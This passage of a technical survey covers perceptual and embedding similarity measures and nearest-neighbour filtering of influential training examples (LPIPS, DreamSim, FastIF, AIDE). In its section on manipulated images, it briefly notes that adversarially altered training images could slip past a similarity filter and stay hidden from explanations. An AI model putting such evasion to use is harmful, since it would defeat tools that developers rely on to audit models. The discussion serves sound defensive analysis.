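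$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\bigl\|w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw})\bigr\|^2 .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying channel by channel. For example, suppose there is only one layer, with one position and two channels, and the activations are $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$. Scaling them to unit length gives $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$, so the differences are $-0.2$ and $0.2$. With weights of 1 and 0.5, these become $-0.2$ and $0.1$, and the distance is $0.04+0.01=0.05$. If both weights were 1, the distance would be 0.08, which is twice the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine).

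### What LPIPS learned from

To find the weights, Zhang and colleagues collected judgements with a two-alternative forced choice. A person sees a reference image and two alternatives, and picks the one closer to the reference. This avoids asking people to rate similarity on a scale, which they find hard to do consistently. A distance measure predicts that the person will pick the alternative at the smaller distance. Zhang and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and adjusted only the channel weights, 1,472 of them for VGG, until the distances predicted people's choices as well as possible.

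Each reference was a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, and during training both alternatives were distorted versions of it. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts, compression, small warps and the typical errors of image-processing networks. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches so that the meaning of the scene would not affect the judgements.

The weights therefore reflect which kinds of damage people notice, not which of two different dogs looks more like a third. LPIPS also compares the same position in both images, so if one photograph has a dog on the left and another has a dog on the right, it mostly compares each dog with background. The deeper layers reduce this problem, since each of their positions covers a large part of the image, but they don't remove it. LPIPS is a reasonable choice for finding near-duplicates or for images with a fixed layout, such as centred digits,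 but it is risky for varied photographs.

### Embeddings and measures fitted to whole images

An embedding covers the whole image, so two images can match even if their contents are in different places. Embeddings commonly come from DINO, a network that learns from images without labels, or CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. The usual distance is 1 minus the cosine between the two embeddings. The network's training affects which images count as close. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) retrieved nearest neighbours with several measures and found that background colour often dominated the results of LPIPS, while object category dominated those of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

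DreamSim introduces a measure of the same name, which adjusts existing image embeddings to match human judgements of whole images. The researchers used an image generator to make 100,000 triplets, each from a prompt such as "an image of a" followed by a category. The three images in a triplet show the same kind of thing but differ in pose, viewpoint, colour or layout. Over ten rounds, crowd workers chose which of two images was more similar to the third, and the researchers discarded a triplet as soon as two workers disagreed. The final dataset, NIGHTS, has 20,019 triplets with an average of seven unanimous votes each.

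Fu and colleagues joined the embeddings of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP and trained under 1% of the parameters. If $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the distances from the reference to the two alternatives, and $\bar y$ is 1 when people chose the second and −1 when they chose the first, the training loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\;0.05-\bar y\,(d_0-d_1)\bigr).$$

The loss is zero once the alternative that people chose is closer by at least 0.05. Agreement with people on held-out triplets rose from 90.8% for the joined embeddings to 96.2%.

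Fu and colleagues then altered the images to find out what affects DreamSim's choices. The choices depended more on the foreground than on the background, changed with colour, shading and structure, and hardly changed when the reference was flipped. In a separate test closer to a filter's task, people compared the ten nearest neighbours that each of five measures retrieved from 30,000 drawings, cartoons and other renditions of objects. They preferred DreamSim's neighbours 36.8% of the time, OpenCLIP's 28.7% and DINO's 19.5%. DreamSim is less suitable when similarity means belonging to the same category, because training on NIGHTS made it agree less with people's judgements of that kind.

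### Agreement rates

People often disagree about similarity, so a measure usually can't score 100%. If four people in five choose the first alternative, a measure that gives the same answer matches 80% of the judgements, while two people picked at random agree only $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of the time. A measure that always matches the majority can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

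The newest broad comparison is *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (Zhao, Lin and Zhu, September 2026). The first two columns of results come from BAPPS (the patch dataset behind LPIPS) and PieAPP (another set of distorted images). PSNR is a standard quality score that ranks images in the same order as pixel distance. DISTS uses network activations, as LPIPS does, but compares their averages over the image.

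| Measure | BAPPS | PieAPP | NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 63.3% | 58.4% | 56.9% |
| SSIM | 64.1% | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| LPIPS | 66.2% | 64.0% | 74.5% |
| CLIP | 62.4% | 67.1% | 83.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 65.3% | 66.1% | 84.8% |
| DINOv3 | 64.0% | 65.1% | 85.1% |
| DISTS | 67.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| DreamSim | 68.3% | 71.9% | 95.7% |
| Another person | 73.1% | 68.7% | 100% |

The figure of 100% in the last row arises because Fu and colleagues kept only unanimous triplets in NIGHTS. DreamSim has an advantage there because it was trained on other triplets from the same dataset, but it also beats LPIPS on BAPPS, where LPIPS has that advantage. The large gap between LPIPS and DISTS on NIGHTS suggests that LPIPS does worse on whole images partly because it matches them position by position, although the two measures differ in other ways too.

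Zhao and colleagues also fitted their own model to BAPPS and tested it on other datasets. It was almost as accurate on PieAPP as a model fitted to that dataset, but much less accurate on NIGHTS than a model fitted to NIGHTS. This is more direct evidence that judgements about distorted patches don't carry over to different images of the same kind of object.

A newer or more accurate network doesn't necessarily agree better with people. Fu and colleagues measured about 90% agreement on NIGHTS for the original DINO, slightly more than Zhao and colleagues found for DINOv3. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites earlier results showing that features from more accurate classifiers matched human judgements less well.

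Hepburn, Santos-Rodriguez and Portilla (2024), in *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions*, object that percentages like these reduce each triplet to right or wrong, which treats a near-tie like a unanimous vote. They instead estimate, for each pair of distances, the probability that a person picks one alternative, and then calculate how likely the actual votes were. A forced choice also tests only the order of two distances, so it doesn't show what a distance of 0.3 means on its own. This matters for anyone who wants a fixed cut-off instead of a fixed number of neighbours.

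A single distance also doesn't specify which kind of similarity matters, and two photographs may share a pose but differ in colour. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, collected about a million judgements in which people picked the odd one out of three images with respect to a named aspect, such as lighting or background. Two people agreed 67.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. LPIPS reached 46.2% and DreamSim 50.5%, since neither can take the aspect into account. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the general models they tested, reached 58.4%. Their own measure, TPIPS, takes the aspect as a text prompt and came within 2.8 points of the human figure. A filter using such a measure could keep training images of birds with similar beaks and ignore the branches they sit on, though TPIPS can't fully separate an aspect from the object's identity.

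### Similar to the person or similar to the model

None of these measures depends on the model whose prediction needs explaining, and Charpiat and colleagues object to this. A distance computed with VGG describes how VGG represents two images, and the choice of layers and weights is arbitrary. Charpiat and colleagues instead use the model itself, measuring the similarity of two inputs by how much a training step that changes the output for one would also change the output for the other.

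Let $f$ be the model's output. The smallest parameter change that raises $f(q)$ by $\epsilon$ is $\epsilon\,\nabla f(q)/\|\nabla f(q)\|^2$. The same change raises $f(z)$ by $\epsilon$ times $\nabla f(q)\cdot\nabla f(z)/\|\nabla f(q)\|^2$. Making this ratio symmetric gives

$$k(q,z)=\frac{\nabla f(q)\cdot\nabla f(z)}{\|\nabla f(q)\|\,\|\nabla f(z)\|}.$$

A value of 1 means that any change to the model's output for one input changes its output for the other equally. The formula resembles the cosine of loss gradients, but it uses the output instead of the loss, so a wrong training label has no effect on it. If only the last layer's weights count, $\nabla f$ is the embedding that enters that layer, and $k$ becomes the cosine between the two embeddings. The explained model's own last-layer embedding therefore gives a version of this similarity that takes less compute.

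Charpiat and colleagues arrived at the definition while trying to explain how a network learned to align satellite photographs with building maps when its training maps were misaligned. After three rounds, the typical error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5. They attribute this to the network averaging the label errors of inputs it treats as similar. A measure of what looks alike to people would be the wrong tool for finding which training examples the network pooled in this way.

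However, images that a model represents almost identically can look completely different to a person. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network represented it almost exactly like a chosen photograph. People then judged whether the result looked more like the photograph or the original noise. They chose the photograph only 5% of the time for a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, compared with 99.5% for a ResNet-50 that had also trained on adversarially altered images. Real training photographs will rarely be as deceptive as these artificial images, but the neighbours from a classifier's embedding that misled people about butterflies and moths were real photographs.

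LPIPS did worse than expected in the same study. Nanda and colleagues used it as a substitute for human judges, and it separated the standard networks from the adversarially trained ones much as people did. But for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, it matched the result to the photograph only 54% of the time, while almost everyone saw the resemblance.

A separate perceptual network such as DreamSim estimates what looks alike to people, while the explained model's own features indicate what the model treats as alike. The perceptual network is better for filtering out examples with no visible connection to the query, because a filter that uses the model's own embedding may let them through. If a developer wants to know what the model confuses, the model's own embedding is better.

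Each measure can hide useful evidence. In the earlier case of the ibex labelled "parachute" because of its sky, the retrieved parachutes revealed the mistake. DreamSim gives more weight to the foreground, so it would probably have ranked those images as distant, and a filter based on it would have removed them. Computing both distances for the most influential examples takes little compute. An example that is close for the model but far for a person is worth inspecting before it is discarded.

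### Manipulated images, medical scans and cost

Measures that use neural networks share the networks' sensitivity to tiny, deliberate changes. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) altered each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels and lowered LPIPS's agreement with people by up to 15 percentage points. In another test, nearly invisible changes pushed almost every image beyond an LPIPS distance of 0.5 from its original, a distance at which earlier work had found visible differences. Retraining the weights on altered images raised agreement under attack from 70% to 75% on one group of distortions, still well below the 83% without an attack. This weakness matters little for a dataset from a trusted source. If outsiders can contribute training images, though, someone could plant an influential image that the filter wrongly treats as distant, and it would never appear in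 an explanation.

Measures tuned on BAPPS or NIGHTS may not suit medical scans. The patches in BAPPS come from ordinary photographs, the NIGHTS images show everyday objects, food, flowers and scenes, and crowd workers judged both. Such a measure might give two chest X-rays a small distance because the patients have a similar build, while a radiologist would compare a faint shadow in one lung. Human similarity judgements improved the examples in the earlier X-ray experiment, so collecting new judgements may be worthwhile. Before relying on a measure, a team can at least ask specialists to make forced choices on the team's own images and check how often the measure agrees with them. With 400 triplets and 75% agreement, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

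The storage and computation required depend mainly on whether the measure reduces each image to a short list of numbers. An embedding of 1,000 numbers takes about 4 kilobytes, so a million training images need 4 gigabytes, and each new query requires one pass through the network and a fast search. LPIPS keeps the activations at every position. With VGG and images of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 6.1 million numbers per image, or roughly 24 terabytes for a million images. Making a shortlist with embeddings and applying LPIPS only to that is more practical.

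TPIPS comes in several versions with the same trade-off. The most accurate version processes both images together, so its results can't be computed in advance. A slightly less accurate version stores embeddings, and Wang and colleagues used it to search 1.7 million images, but it needs a separate set of embeddings for every aspect. The gradient similarity of Charpiat and colleagues takes the most space to store in full, because each gradient has one entry for every model parameter.

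### Similarity between texts

Word overlap is the counterpart of pixel distance for text. The simplest version, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number that appear in either. "The film was dull from start to finish" has a similarity of 0.78 to "The film was superb from start to finish", but only 0.17 to "I was bored throughout the movie". TF-IDF improves on this by giving rare words more weight. BM25, a standard formula in search engines, also adjusts for the length of a text and gives each repetition of a word less weight than the last. None of these measures counts "film" and "movie" as a match. Text embeddings capture such similarities because a language model places passages with related meanings close together. The distance between embeddings is again usually 1 minus the cosine.

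The choice between similarity as a person judges it and similarity as the model represents it also applies to text. An external embedding model and the explained language model's internal states may give different similarity scores for the same documents. In November 2026, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compared 12 methods based on word overlap, external embeddings, internal states, or gradients (including an influence function). Its experiments covered seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on five datasets, and scored 1,000 random documents for each combination of model and dataset.

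Rankings from different kinds of methods had little in common, and the correlation between gradient methods and embeddings was negligible. The study also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Between methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when a word-overlap method was paired with an embedding method. These patterns changed little from one model to another.

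A closer look at 60 pairs of neighbour lists suggested some reasons. BM25 often matched documents because they shared stock instructions. Gradients and embeddings more often grouped documents by the structure of the task or the kind of answer. Some of their lists put refusals of unsafe requests next to questions about the model's knowledge cutoff date, even though the two have no topic in common.

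For a low-compute first pass before a compute-intensive method, the study recommends a method of the same kind, such as a simple gradient score before an influence function. A similarity filter is instead meant to add something that the influence score lacks. But the low agreement means that closeness in an embedding predicts influence poorly, so a strict text filter may discard many of the documents with the highest influence scores. The study didn't retrain any models without the top-ranked documents, so it can't show which method's ranking is more accurate.

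## Filtering influential examples by nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour filter keeps only the training examples closest to the query, then ranks them by influence. This excludes outliers far from the query, however high their influence scores. Unlike relative influence, the filter does not change the scores, so each score still estimates the effect of removing that example.

### The procedure

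The filter needs a trained model, its training data and a distance measure. It has seven steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every training example and store the results. If the embeddings come from the explained model itself, recompute them whenever the model changes.
2. Compute the query's embedding in the same way and search the stored ones for its nearest neighbours.
3. Keep the nearest $k$ training examples, or all those within a radius $r$ of the query.
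4. Calculate influence scores for these candidates only, pairing the query with its predicted label.
5. Put supporting and opposing examples in separate lists, and rank each list by the size of the score.
6. Go down each list from the top and skip any example that is almost identical to one already chosen.
7. Show the label, distance and influence of each chosen example.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes both ways of choosing the candidates. Taking the $k$ nearest examples makes the computing time predictable, but some of them may be far from the query. Taking every example within a fixed radius guarantees a minimum similarity but may yield thousands of candidates or none. A developer can also combine the two by keeping at most $k$ examples within the radius.

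Separate lists are important because a single ranking by the size of the score would mix evidence for the prediction with evidence against it. Bacha and George point out that a training example can oppose a prediction because the model treats it as similar to the query although it has a different label. Someone who suspects an error needs to see such examples, and a list of supporting examples would leave them out.

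Readers need both numbers because a close match did not necessarily influence the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the same warning about its own system, which retrieves training text by similarity.

### Hard cut-offs and soft weights

Suppose five training examples have the following invented scores for one query. Example A is an outlier. The last column is the influence multiplied by 1 minus the distance, which is one way to favour close examples without excluding distant ones.

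| Example | Distance | Influence | Influence × (1 − distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 6.0 | 1.32 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.25 | −0.7 | −0.53 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.55 | 2.0 | 0.90 |

A ranks first by a wide margin when examples are ranked by influence alone. With $k=3$, the filter removes A and keeps B, C and D, so B leads the supporting list and C is the only opposing example. D passes the filter because it is close, but its influence is almost zero, so presenting it as a cause of the prediction would be misleading. Requiring a minimum influence score would exclude it.

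A radius of 0.6 also keeps E, which then ranks first. Setting $k=4$ has the same effect, and $k=5$ puts A back at the top. So the explanation's first example changes each time $k$ rises by one, although the model stays the same.

A soft weight avoids such jumps, since a small change in distance causes only a small change in the score. But A still ranks first in the last column. Squaring the weight would lower A's score to 0.29, behind B at 0.56 and E at 0.41, but if A's influence were 20 instead of 6, A would score 0.97 and rank first again. Because gradient lengths vary so widely, no soft weight is certain to remove a strong outlier unless it falls to zero at some distance. Combining a generous hard cut-off with a soft weight inside it would be safer, as would applying the soft weight to relative influence, which does not grow with gradient length.

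### FastIF

Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) introduced a nearest-neighbour shortlist in *FASTIF* to save computing time, not to make explanations easier to understand. They further trained the language model BERT on MultiNLI, a dataset of more than 390,000 sentence pairs, to tell whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Only the upper layers, with about 14.7 million parameters, were trainable, but finding the most influential training examples for one query still took more than two hours.

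FastIF calculates influence only for the query's nearest neighbours, measured by the straight-line distance between the model's final representations of two inputs. It therefore misses any influential example that is not among those neighbours. Mucsányi and colleagues expect influential training examples to look similar to the query, but Guo and colleagues tested the assumption and found that it holds only in part.

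For 100 queries, half of which the model had got wrong, they calculated influence over the whole training set and checked how many of the most influential examples were in the shortlist of neighbours. A shortlist of 50,000 contained close to 60% of them, and a shortlist of 5,000 contained about 20%. Random shortlists of the same sizes would have contained about 15% and 1.5%, so neighbours are much more likely than other examples to be influential. But a shortlist of 5,000 is already far too long for anyone to read, and it misses about 80% of the most influential examples.

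The gradient of a classifier's last layer helps to explain both results. Let $h$ be an example's embedding, and let $r$ be the list of the model's errors on it, which are the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. For this layer, the dot product of two gradients is

$$g_q\cdot g_z=(r_q\cdot r_z)\,(h_q\cdot h_z).$$

Similar embeddings make the second factor large, so neighbours tend to have high influence scores. But the first factor grows with the model's error on the training example, as it does in logistic regression, so a distant outlier can still score higher than a close example. The other layers and the inverse Hessian also weaken the link between influence and distance.

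When the model's prediction was correct, the shortlist kept more of the top opposing examples than of the top supporting ones, and the reverse was true when the prediction was wrong. Users of the method also need to check the sign, because Guo and colleagues call an example positively influential when it raises the query's loss, which is the opposite of the convention used here.

The next table gives the average time per query. The "faster Hessian step" estimates the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient from very small random samples of the data.

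| Shortlist | Original Hessian step, one GPU | Faster Hessian step, one GPU | Faster Hessian step, four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Over 2 hours | – | – |
| 10,000 neighbours | 14.7 min | 6.6 min | 2.4 min |
| 1,000 neighbours | 10.9 min | 3.1 min | 1.5 min |

The full method is about 80 times as fast as the original, but the shortlist alone accounts for a factor of only eight to ten. In the first column, scoring 9,000 more neighbours adds 3.8 minutes, or about 25 seconds per thousand. With a shortlist of 1,000, the Hessian step must therefore take more than ten of the eleven minutes. Going below 1,000 saves almost no time, so a developer can decide whether to use a smaller $k$ based only on the quality of the explanation.

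Guo and colleagues report correlations above 95% between the fast influence scores and the original ones. FastIF scores only the examples on the shortlist, so these correlations support the faster Hessian step but not the shortlist. For ten queries, Guo and colleagues also deleted up to 100 of the most influential examples and retrained the model. The query's loss changed by similar amounts whether the examples came from the shortlist or from a full search. This is encouraging, because the shortlist must have missed many of the top examples. But deleting a single example had little effect in such a large dataset, and the clearest changes came from deleting more examples than an explanation would show.

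### Which embedding to search

The choice of embedding affects how many influential examples a shortlist keeps. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*. They studied a text-to-image model trained on about 100,000 captioned photographs. Their most accurate attribution method makes the model unlearn a generated picture, then measures how much worse the model does on each training photograph. This takes over two hours per picture, so for most pictures they ran it only on the 10,000 photographs whose DINO embeddings were closest to the picture's. For Stable Diffusion, a much larger model, they used CLIP to shortlist 100,000 of 400 million images.

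They also tested how well closeness alone finds influential photographs. For each method and each of 110 generated pictures, they deleted the 500 photographs that the method ranked highest, retrained the model from scratch and measured the rise in the picture's loss. Deleting random photographs also raised the loss, by 3.51 thousandths. The last column therefore subtracts this amount from each method's rise and gives the result as a share of the slow method's.

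| Ranking of the training photographs | Rise in loss (thousandths) | Share of the slow method's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 3.59 | 3% |
| DINOv2 embedding | 3.89 | 16% |
| CLIP image embedding | 4.18 | 29% |
| DINO embedding | 4.76 | 54% |
| Embedding trained to predict influence | 5.28 | 76% |
| Slow unlearning method | 5.83 | 100% |

Pixel distance was hardly better than chance, and the original DINO did far better than its successor. A newer embedding is therefore not a safe choice unless it has been tested on the model in question. When Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict influence for Stable Diffusion, caption embeddings mattered more than image embeddings, so the best embedding for one generator may not suit another.

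The embedding that came closest to the slow method takes 19 milliseconds per query. Wang and colleagues trained it on the slow method's rankings, starting from DINO embeddings of the images and CLIP embeddings of the captions. Filtering with it would lose fewer influential examples than filtering with ordinary DINO, but might let odd examples through, because a small distance means that an example is probably influential, not that a person would see a resemblance.

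Literature searches found no published influence filter that uses LPIPS or another learned perceptual metric. The evidence for filtering comes from feature-space filters, which measure distance between a neural network's internal representations without fitting that distance to human judgements. *Cross-Domain Cascaded Deep Feature Translation* (2019) used LPIPS to search a whole dataset of giraffe and zebra photographs, but without influence scores. Even the closest matches differed in pose, scale and the parts of the animal they showed.

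A developer could replace the embedding with DreamSim or LPIPS without changing the rest of the procedure. But FastIF's recall figures depend on the explained model's own representation, so they would not apply to the new filter, which may well discard more of the influential examples.

### AIDE

*AIDE* (2024) combines influence and similarity in one score instead of filtering out examples by distance. It is by Nematov and colleagues, who also ran the planted-rule test. The method calculates influence for the whole training set, so it takes at least as much computing time as an ordinary influence function. It then sorts the training examples into four groups by their label and the sign of their influence.

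| | Same label as the prediction | Different label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive influence | Support | Support by contrast |
| Negative influence | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

If the model predicts that a message is spam, the support group contains similar spam messages. The oppose group contains similar ordinary messages, which suggest that the message may not be spam. The support-by-contrast group contains ordinary messages that help the model separate the two classes, and the oppose-by-contrast group contains spam messages that make this message look unlike spam. A reader who accepts the prediction sees the support and support-by-contrast groups. If the query is ambiguous, the reader compares the support and oppose groups. If the prediction is wrong, the reader sees all four groups.

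With two classes, the supporting examples for one label are exactly the opposing examples for the other. If the model gives label $y$ a probability of $p$, and $\bar y$ is the other label, then

$$I\bigl(z,(x_q,y)\bigr)=-\frac{1-p}{p}\;I\bigl(z,(x_q,\bar y)\bigr).$$

Switching the query's label reverses the sign of every score and multiplies them all by the same factor, so the order within each list stays the same. Readers can therefore treat the list of examples opposing "spam" as the list supporting "not spam".

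The next step removes examples with weak influence. Let $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ be the first and third quartiles of the influence scores. AIDE keeps positive scores above $Q_3+3(Q_3-Q_1)$ and negative scores below $Q_1-3(Q_3-Q_1)$. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about one in a million would pass at each end. In practice more pass because a few examples have extreme scores, and these examples are often outliers. The similarity term then has to separate the relevant examples from the rest.

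From each group, AIDE chooses a set $E$ of a fixed size that maximises

$$\sum_{z\in E}\bigl(\alpha\,|I(z,q)|+\beta\,P(z,q)\bigr)+\gamma\,D(E).$$

The proximity $P$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the training example and the query. The diversity $D$ is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of chosen examples. At each step, the method adds the example that raises the total most. Nematov and colleagues give the weights as $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.5$ for all experiments, but they also write that they gave influence the higher weight for images, so it is unclear which weights produced their image results.

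These weights are meaningful only if influence and proximity have comparable scales, and the formula doesn't rescale influence. In the invented example, if proximity is 1 minus distance and diversity is ignored, A scores 1.38, B 0.81 and E 0.76, so A, the outlier, still ranks first. Dividing every influence score by the largest one changes the order to B, D, E and A, which puts the outlier last but puts D second even though it has almost no influence. Rescaling therefore makes the earlier cut-off for weak influence essential. The same scaling problem arises in *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025), which adds a TracIn score to a CLIP similarity to choose text descriptions for classes of images.

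### Outliers that resemble the query

Nematov and colleagues filter influential examples by proximity instead of penalising high-loss examples, because an outlier can be the best explanation for a similar outlier. One query was a photograph of a dog and a fish, which the model labelled "dog" instead of the correct "fish". The opposing examples suggested that whoever labelled the data had used "fish" for pictures containing both animals, and that the model had not learned this convention well. Another query was a joke about old ladies with tattoos, which the dataset labels as spam. Two of its three supporting examples were similar humorous observations also labelled "spam", which explains a prediction that would otherwise seem arbitrary.

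Relative influence could rank such examples much lower, whereas a distance filter removes only distant outliers. In the planted-rule test, 80–99% of AIDE's examples met the rule's condition, compared with 52–93% for the plain influence function and 10–59% for relative influence. Proximity may have directly helped AIDE, since French messages probably have similar embeddings whether or not the model learned a rule about them.

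The method also exposed a possible shortcut. For a photograph of a fish that the model had misclassified as a dog, both the supporting and the opposing examples contained people. Nematov and colleagues inferred that the model used the presence of people as evidence for the dog class, and they found other misclassified fish photographs with people in them. They would also have needed to count how many photographs of people with fish the model classified correctly to confirm this.

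### AIDE's user study

The study had 33 unpaid volunteers, of whom 16 described their knowledge of machine learning as expert or advanced and 17 as intermediate or beginner. They saw an explanation for each of three image predictions, one correct, one wrong and one ambiguous, and rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. The table shows how many agreed strongly or somewhat.

| Statement | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction | Ambiguous prediction |
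|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation helped me understand the prediction | 31 of 33 | 26 of 33 | 24 of 33 |
| The explanation was clear | 30 of 33 | 25 of 33 | 26 of 33 |

Twenty-nine participants rated the method as a whole as effective, and thirty-two thought the contrast between groups helped. The support group was the most popular, with 80–100% agreement that it was useful, depending on the participants' expertise and the type of prediction. Agreement for the other three groups ranged from 60% to 81%.

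The explanations received their lowest ratings for understanding on the wrong and ambiguous predictions, where people need help most. Nematov and colleagues also did not test other methods for comparison, because AIDE shows more examples and participants might have guessed that the researchers preferred it. They acknowledge that a separate control group would have avoided this problem. Participants rated the explanations but did not have to judge whether predictions were right, so a favourable rating may mean only that the examples looked convincing.

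### Queries without close neighbours

If a query is unlike anything in the training set, a fixed $k$ still returns $k$ examples, and a reader may take them for good matches. A radius returns an empty list, which shows the reader that no training example is close. To choose a radius, a developer can measure how far ordinary test inputs are from their nearest training examples. If 95% of them have a neighbour within 0.4, a query whose nearest neighbour is at 0.7 is unusual, and the software should flag it. It could then show the unfiltered influential examples with their distances, marked as poor matches.

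### Neighbours from a single class

Training a classifier moves the embeddings of different classes apart, so a query's nearest neighbours in the model's own embedding may all have the predicted label. If they do, the filter removes the opposing examples from other classes, and every picture the reader sees appears to confirm the prediction. This is a serious risk because people in the bird study who saw only neighbours with the predicted label rejected just a third of the wrong predictions.

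Searching each class separately solves this. The filter can keep the nearest $k$ examples from the predicted class and the nearest $k$ from the second most probable class, then calculate influence for both sets. The examples from the second class may be farther away, and their distances let the reader judge how strong the alternative is. With many classes, a developer must decide whether to show the alternatives together or one at a time. Nematov and colleagues describe both options for AIDE but tested the method only with two classes.

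### Near-duplicates

Several frames from one video, or copies of one text, can fill the shortlist. Removing these near-duplicates after ranking may leave only one example, so the filter should raise $k$ until it has enough distinct candidates.

AIDE's diversity term protects only weakly against copies in longer lists. Suppose the method can add either an exact copy of an example it has already chosen or a different example whose similarity to the chosen one is 0.5, and all other similarities are equal. In a list of two, adding the different example raises the total score by 0.25. A list of five has ten pairs, so the same choice raises the total by only 0.025, and a slightly higher influence score is enough for the method to choose the copy. Nematov and colleagues also set a maximum similarity between chosen examples, which is more reliable.

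Copies also cause problems before the selection begins. Yu and colleagues changed one property of a training corpus at a time and found that redundancy made attribution less accurate. If three copies of a picture each have an influence of 0.4, a different picture with an influence of 0.9 will rank above them, although the copies together may matter more. Influence functions are linear, so the estimated effect of removing several examples is the sum of their scores. The explanation can therefore show one copy with the combined score of 1.2 and mention the other two.

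### Choosing $k$

If $k$ is no larger than the number of examples shown, influence affects only their order, and the result is an ordinary nearest-neighbour explanation. A few neighbours can be enough when the prediction is computed from them. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a nearest-neighbour classifier makes the prediction from a network's embeddings, and a few training examples account for its output without a loss of accuracy. An ordinary network doesn't compute its prediction from neighbours, so a small $k$ doesn't guarantee that the examples shown account for its output.

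If $k$ is too large, the shortlist includes the outliers again. FastIF's shortlists of 1,000 to 10,000 examples suit its dataset of 390,000 and its aim of saving time. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, so a shortlist of 10,000 could include the whole predicted class, with all its mislabelled and ambiguous images.

A developer can choose $k$ by running a few hundred queries with several values, such as 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. For each value, the checks described earlier measure how often the same examples recur and how high their losses are. A sharp rise in both suggests that distant outliers have started to pass the filter. These checks set an upper limit on $k$, while the lower limit depends on how much influential evidence the explanation can omit.

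## Testing whether the filtered examples still explain the model

A nearest-neighbour filter returns examples that look like the query even when the prediction depended on something else. Anyone who sees only those examples will probably assume, perhaps wrongly, that the resemblance explains the prediction.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a dataset in which every aeroplane appears against a blue sky, so a classifier may learn to associate the sky with the label "aeroplane". Suppose it does, and gives that label to a photograph of a gliding gull. The most influential training images are aeroplanes of every shape against a clear sky. DreamSim's distance depends mainly on the foreground, so filtering with it might keep only white gliders with long, thin wings. A reader would then conclude that the classifier had mistaken the gull's wings for a glider's, and would not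 expect it to label a balloon against a blue sky "aeroplane".

The filter can hide mislabelled images in the same way. Suppose an animal shelter's photographs of caged cats are all labelled "dog", and the model calls a caged rabbit a dog. The cat photographs are the strongest support for that prediction, because the model learned from them to associate cage bars with dogs. If the perceptual distance depends on the animals, the filter may replace the cats with small, long-eared dogs. The prediction then looks like an understandable mistake about ears, and nobody finds the labelling error.

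Training examples can influence a language model's response to a question without closely resembling that question. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for the training examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. For a test question about how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world, one of the supporting examples they found was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Declining to answer suits both, but their topics differ, so a strict text-similarity filter would probably exclude the example.

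Sindlinger and colleagues describe similar evidence from grammar. Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text, and the model still learned the construction from related ones. Dai and colleagues studied 15 grammatical phenomena and deleted the most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon being tested. Accuracy fell more than when they deleted the same number of random sentences. A filter that kept only sentences with the same construction would have hidden these causes.

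However, similar examples are often influential. FastIF's neighbours, for instance, were much more likely than random examples to be among the most influential. The choice of distance also matters. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020) reports that the neighbours of misclassified texts, in the model's own representation, often included mislabelled examples and revealed misleading cues. A classifier that relies on the sky would probably place the gull close to aeroplanes of all shapes, so a filter based on the classifier's embedding might expose the cue. Researchers therefore have to test whether a filter hides or exposes the cause for each model and distance.

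### Tests with a randomised model and with class labels

Hanawa and colleagues proposed three minimum requirements for explanations that show similar examples. They tested 14 scores on six datasets of images, text and tables, using logistic regression and neural networks. For each test, they trained a model ten times and explained 500 random test cases each time.

The randomised-model test ranks the training examples once with the trained model and once with a model with randomly initialised parameters. If the two rankings correlate strongly, the score depends on the inputs and not on what the model learned. The same-class test requires the top-ranked example to have the label that the model predicted. For the same-subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues merged each dataset's classes at random into two larger ones, then checked whether the top-ranked example came from the query's original class.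 If cats and frogs are merged into the same class, a frog does not count as a match for a cat.

The table shows the average share of queries that passed the two class tests.

| Score | Randomised-model test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance between inputs | Failed | 62% | 64% |
| Cosine of last-layer embeddings | Passed | 89% | 64% |
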